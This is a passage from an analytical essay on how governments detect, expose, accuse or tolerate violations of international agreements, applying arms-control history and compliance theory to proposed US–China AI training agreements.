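The 12% is an average, and a violator can often lower its risk by choosing when to violate. Suppose the partner would make an accusation in 50% of the cases it detected in ordinary months, but in only 10% of those it detected shortly before a summit or an election. If the other two chances stay the same, the risk of a real response is 20% in ordinary months and 4% shortly before a summit or an election. A violator can identify these periods without spying, because summits, elections and trade deadlines are public.

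A government that wants to cheat can also choose violations its partner is likely to overlook. The safest ones have an innocent explanation, could be the work of a private company and seem too small to quarrel over. Over a longer period, the government could make its partner more reluctant to accuse it by deepening their trade or offering the partner's leader another agreement. Honest governments do both too, so neither is evidence of cheating.

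A government unsure how much its partner will tolerate can try something minor first. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, describes a possible case. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward. The Soviet Union put some of its Pechora-type radars as far as 400 km from the border, where their compliance was arguable, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought that this silence contributed to Moscow's decision to build the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 km from the nearest border.

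Chayes and Chayes present this as speculation, and they note that the United States tested limits too. While modifying missile silos in the 1970s, it covered them with opaque shelters, although it had promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede monitoring.

A violator could learn quickly from such tests. Suppose it thinks its partner is equally likely to be timid, making accusations over 30% of the violations it detects, or firm, making accusations over 90%. The chance of detection is 80% either way. After one small violation that draws no accusation, the violator should put the chance that its partner is timid at 73%, and after two, at 88%.

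A government that protests a violation privately and then gives up may weaken deterrence more than one that says nothing. Silence leaves the violator unsure whether its partner noticed, but after an abandoned complaint the violator knows that its partner had the evidence and let the matter drop. Private protest can still work, as it seems to have done with the Soviet radar tests of the 1970s.

Other countries also learn from violations. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow studied NPT members other than the five recognised nuclear powers between 1968 and 2010. Members were more likely to have a nuclear weapons programme when the number of violators had risen over the previous three years. Among countries already at high risk of seeking the bomb, the probability of having a programme was about 25 percentage points higher when the treaty's compliance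 record was slightly worsening than when it was slightly improving.

Kaplow counts violations with hindsight, and governments at the time may not have known about all of them. But the result held when Kaplow assumed that some governments learned of new programmes five years late. It also held for violations outside a country's region, so fear of a neighbour's bomb is unlikely to fully explain it.

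This finding gives some support to Carnegie and Carson's worry that news of one violation encourages others. But Kaplow concludes that governments should put the treaty's record ahead of good relations with a violator. The NPT allows 18 months to bring a nuclear inspection agreement into force, yet Washington tolerated Saudi Arabia's failure to do so for 20 years. Hiding violations protects a treaty's reputation only if they stay hidden, and tolerating them gives friendly governments less reason to comply.

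### Exposure by others

A government can overlook a violation quietly only while it controls the evidence. Others may have their own evidence, or may force the government to release what it has.

Outside analysts are most useful when a violation requires a large new building. Public counts of chips and data centres, such as Epoch AI's, already make some sites hard to ignore. Scher notes that nuclear inspectors routinely collect published scientific papers, and that people who defy a ban on AI research might publish their findings out of conviction. But usually only governments have evidence of what a cluster is computing and on whose orders.

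Whistleblowers can supply information that satellites miss, such as the purpose of a frontier training run and who approved it. Such a run involves many skilled people, any of whom might know these things. Scher suggests secure reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and payments modelled on an American programme for reporting financial misconduct. That programme gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

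These incentives would probably work better in countries with independent courts and newspapers than in China, so they could expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones. A reluctant government can also easily dismiss one person's testimony unless documents support it.

A whistleblower could instead come from the government that is keeping quiet. Leaks to newspapers forced Washington to deal with the ring magnets in 1996 and the North Korean tunnels in 1998. But an official who leaks classified intelligence risks prison, and a government can make leaks less likely by limiting the evidence to a few people.

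Rival firms have a commercial reason to report violations. Kaplow points out that trade agreements can do without strong formal monitoring because businesses that lose sales will complain to their governments. An AI developer could complain in the same way if a foreign competitor released a model that its declared training runs could not explain. The developer would have much less evidence if the competitor's government kept the model for its own armed forces or intelligence services.

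Legislatures can require the government to report what it knows. This publicity does not always destroy an agreement. Chayes and Chayes observe that the reports to Congress on Soviet violations prompted no serious move to leave the treaties. But legislators depend on the executive for most of their intelligence, and officials have refused to share findings or have softened them. Legislators have the most influence when they control money that the agreement needs, or when they have learned from a leak what to ask for.

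Allied intelligence services can collect their own evidence, and an ally that feels more threatened may be less willing to wait. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear reactor that had been under construction since 2001. The strike revealed an early-stage weapons effort, as Kaplow notes. But an ally that relies on Washington for protection or intelligence might agree to stay quiet about a less pressing threat.

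Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, built on their intelligence services, alongside the joint technical body. This would make it harder for one party to control all the evidence, but each service would still report to a government that might prefer not to use the evidence.

Fear of being overtaken is a pressure within the government, and it is strongest when the two countries are nearly equal. If the follower Gan describes had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so the leader would have little time to wait for a better moment to speak up. But a government that fears being overtaken may still choose to match the violation secretly instead of exposing it.

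Several weak sources of exposure can together have a substantial effect, just as several weak pressures can. Suppose analysts, whistleblowers, rival firms, legislators and allied services each have an independent 10% chance of exposing a violation that the government has detected and hidden. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. Combined with the government's 30% chance of accusing, this raises the probability that a detected violation becomes public to about 59%. If the other two chances stay at 80% and 50%, the violator's risk of a real response almost doubles, from 12% to 23%.

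That result assumes that a government responds as firmly to outside exposure as to its own accusation. If the chance of a response to outside exposure is only 30%, because officials can call the evidence unproven, the total risk is about 19%. The sources would not be fully independent either, since a legislator, a journalist and an ally might all rely on the same leak.

### When an accusation is wrong

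Governments also make false accusations. Before invading in March 2003, the United States accused Iraq of rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and keeping chemical and biological weapons. Investigators later found no revived nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Kaplow calls nuclear false alarms rare and describes this as the most prominent one.

Few of the five pressures restrained Washington. President George W. Bush had no agreement with Baghdad to defend, and he had already called Iraq part of an "axis of evil", so an accusation would not embarrass him. Ambiguous evidence made the charge easier to sustain. American officials said that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, but investigators later concluded that the tubes were for artillery rockets. A government that risks little by making an accusation has less reason to test its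 evidence, so some of the pressures that keep governments silent also make them more careful about what they allege.

How sure a government should be before accusing a partner depends on what the accusation would lead to. In the accusation formula, a false charge that leads to war has a far higher *F* than one that leads to an unnecessary inspection. With *G* at 10 and *K* at 3, increasing *F* from 6 to 40 raises the threshold from 56% to 86%. A government that is 77% sure of a violation might therefore be justified in demanding access to a data centre but not in bombing it. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by the time the invasion began.

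False charges can also undermine deterrence, because punishment discourages cheating only if states that cheat are more likely to be punished than states that comply. Suppose a cheat has a 12% chance of punishment and a compliant state has a 2% chance, so cheating adds 10 percentage points to the risk. If the accuser lowers its standard of evidence and the chances rise to 24% and 14%, cheating still adds only 10 points. Doubling the chance of accusation strengthens deterrence only if the extra accusations are mostly true, for instance because the government stops holding back findings it already considers well supported.

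### Managing compliance or enforcing it

An accusation may be the wrong response even to a real breach. Chayes and Chayes argue that states generally tend to comply with their treaties and rarely violate them on purpose. Breaches more often come from ambiguous wording, a government's inability to do what it promised, or the time that large changes take.

Their examples include the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half of the member states had fully reported their use of these chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without technical help, so the other members arranged for experts to study the problem.

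AI agreements would produce similar breaches. A host country might lack the staff to find out who is renting its data centres, or a laboratory might misjudge how to count a training run split between two sites. In these cases, help, clearer rules and patient discussion would do more good than a public accusation.

Chayes and Chayes also think that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. They compare this with American highways, where police usually tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit. The Krasnoyarsk dispute partly fits their argument, because Washington never seriously considered leaving the treaty while it pressed Moscow to dismantle the radar.

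They expect states to demand stricter compliance when security is at stake, and they do not recommend tolerating every violation. They accept that an egregious violation by a major power could cause a treaty to collapse. A large secret training run by one of only two parties would plausibly be that serious.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that states mostly comply with their agreements, but question whether this shows that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who finds that the district's orchestras make few mistakes even though rehearsals have fallen by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. In the same way, states may comply without much enforcement because they choose agreements that require little of them.

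Downs and colleagues call this the depth of an agreement, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The interim SALT agreement was shallow because its freeze let the two sides keep about as many land-based launchers as they already had or were building. Deeper agreements offer larger gains from cheating, so they need stronger penalties. In their illustrative model of a trade agreement, a two-period punishment can sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

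On their account, a penalty that is certain to be imposed deters a violation if the violator would lose at least as much as it gained. If the chance of punishment is only 12%, the penalty has to be more than eight times the gain, which may be more than any government is willing to impose. Governments that often overlook violations therefore need severe penalties to deter them, but their threats to impose those penalties are less credible.

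The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the major powers' warships from 1923, supports the argument by Downs and colleagues that self-interest causes some violations. Japan broke the treaty systematically and often secretly. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about or suspected. Nobody can know whether a firmer response would have worked.

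Both sides of the debate cite oil pollution from tankers. For more than 20 years, an international limit on how much oil ships could discharge had little success. In 1978 governments began requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that ports could bar or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The rule probably worked because violations were easy to detect, the penalty was costly, and ports could apply it without a head of government accusing anyone.

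An AI agreement could copy this by suspending chip deliveries to any large data centre without a current monitoring certificate. Trade law offers another model. Under the old world trade rules, a country accused of a violation could block the ruling against it. Since the 1990s, rulings have taken effect unless every member objects. Like the old trade rules, the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory.

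Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some deep arms agreements of the late Cold War had little provision for enforcement, and that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than penalties have.

Whether breaches of an AI agreement can be managed or need enforcement depends largely on how deep the agreement is. Daley's reference agreement only requires states to declare large runs, so many of its problems could be managed. A cap on training would need enforcement if it held states well below what they could otherwise build. An agreement can also become deeper while its text stays the same. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating roughly doubles over the first two years of the pause, because the growing stock of chips makes a secret programme faster. As an agreement deepens, parties that began by managing breaches might have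 to start punishing them.

Governments may not want strong penalties. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders keep penalties in trade agreements low enough that they can cheat when domestic pressure is strong. A government that thought it might one day need a secret training run of its own would have the same reason to keep the penalties in an AI agreement weak.
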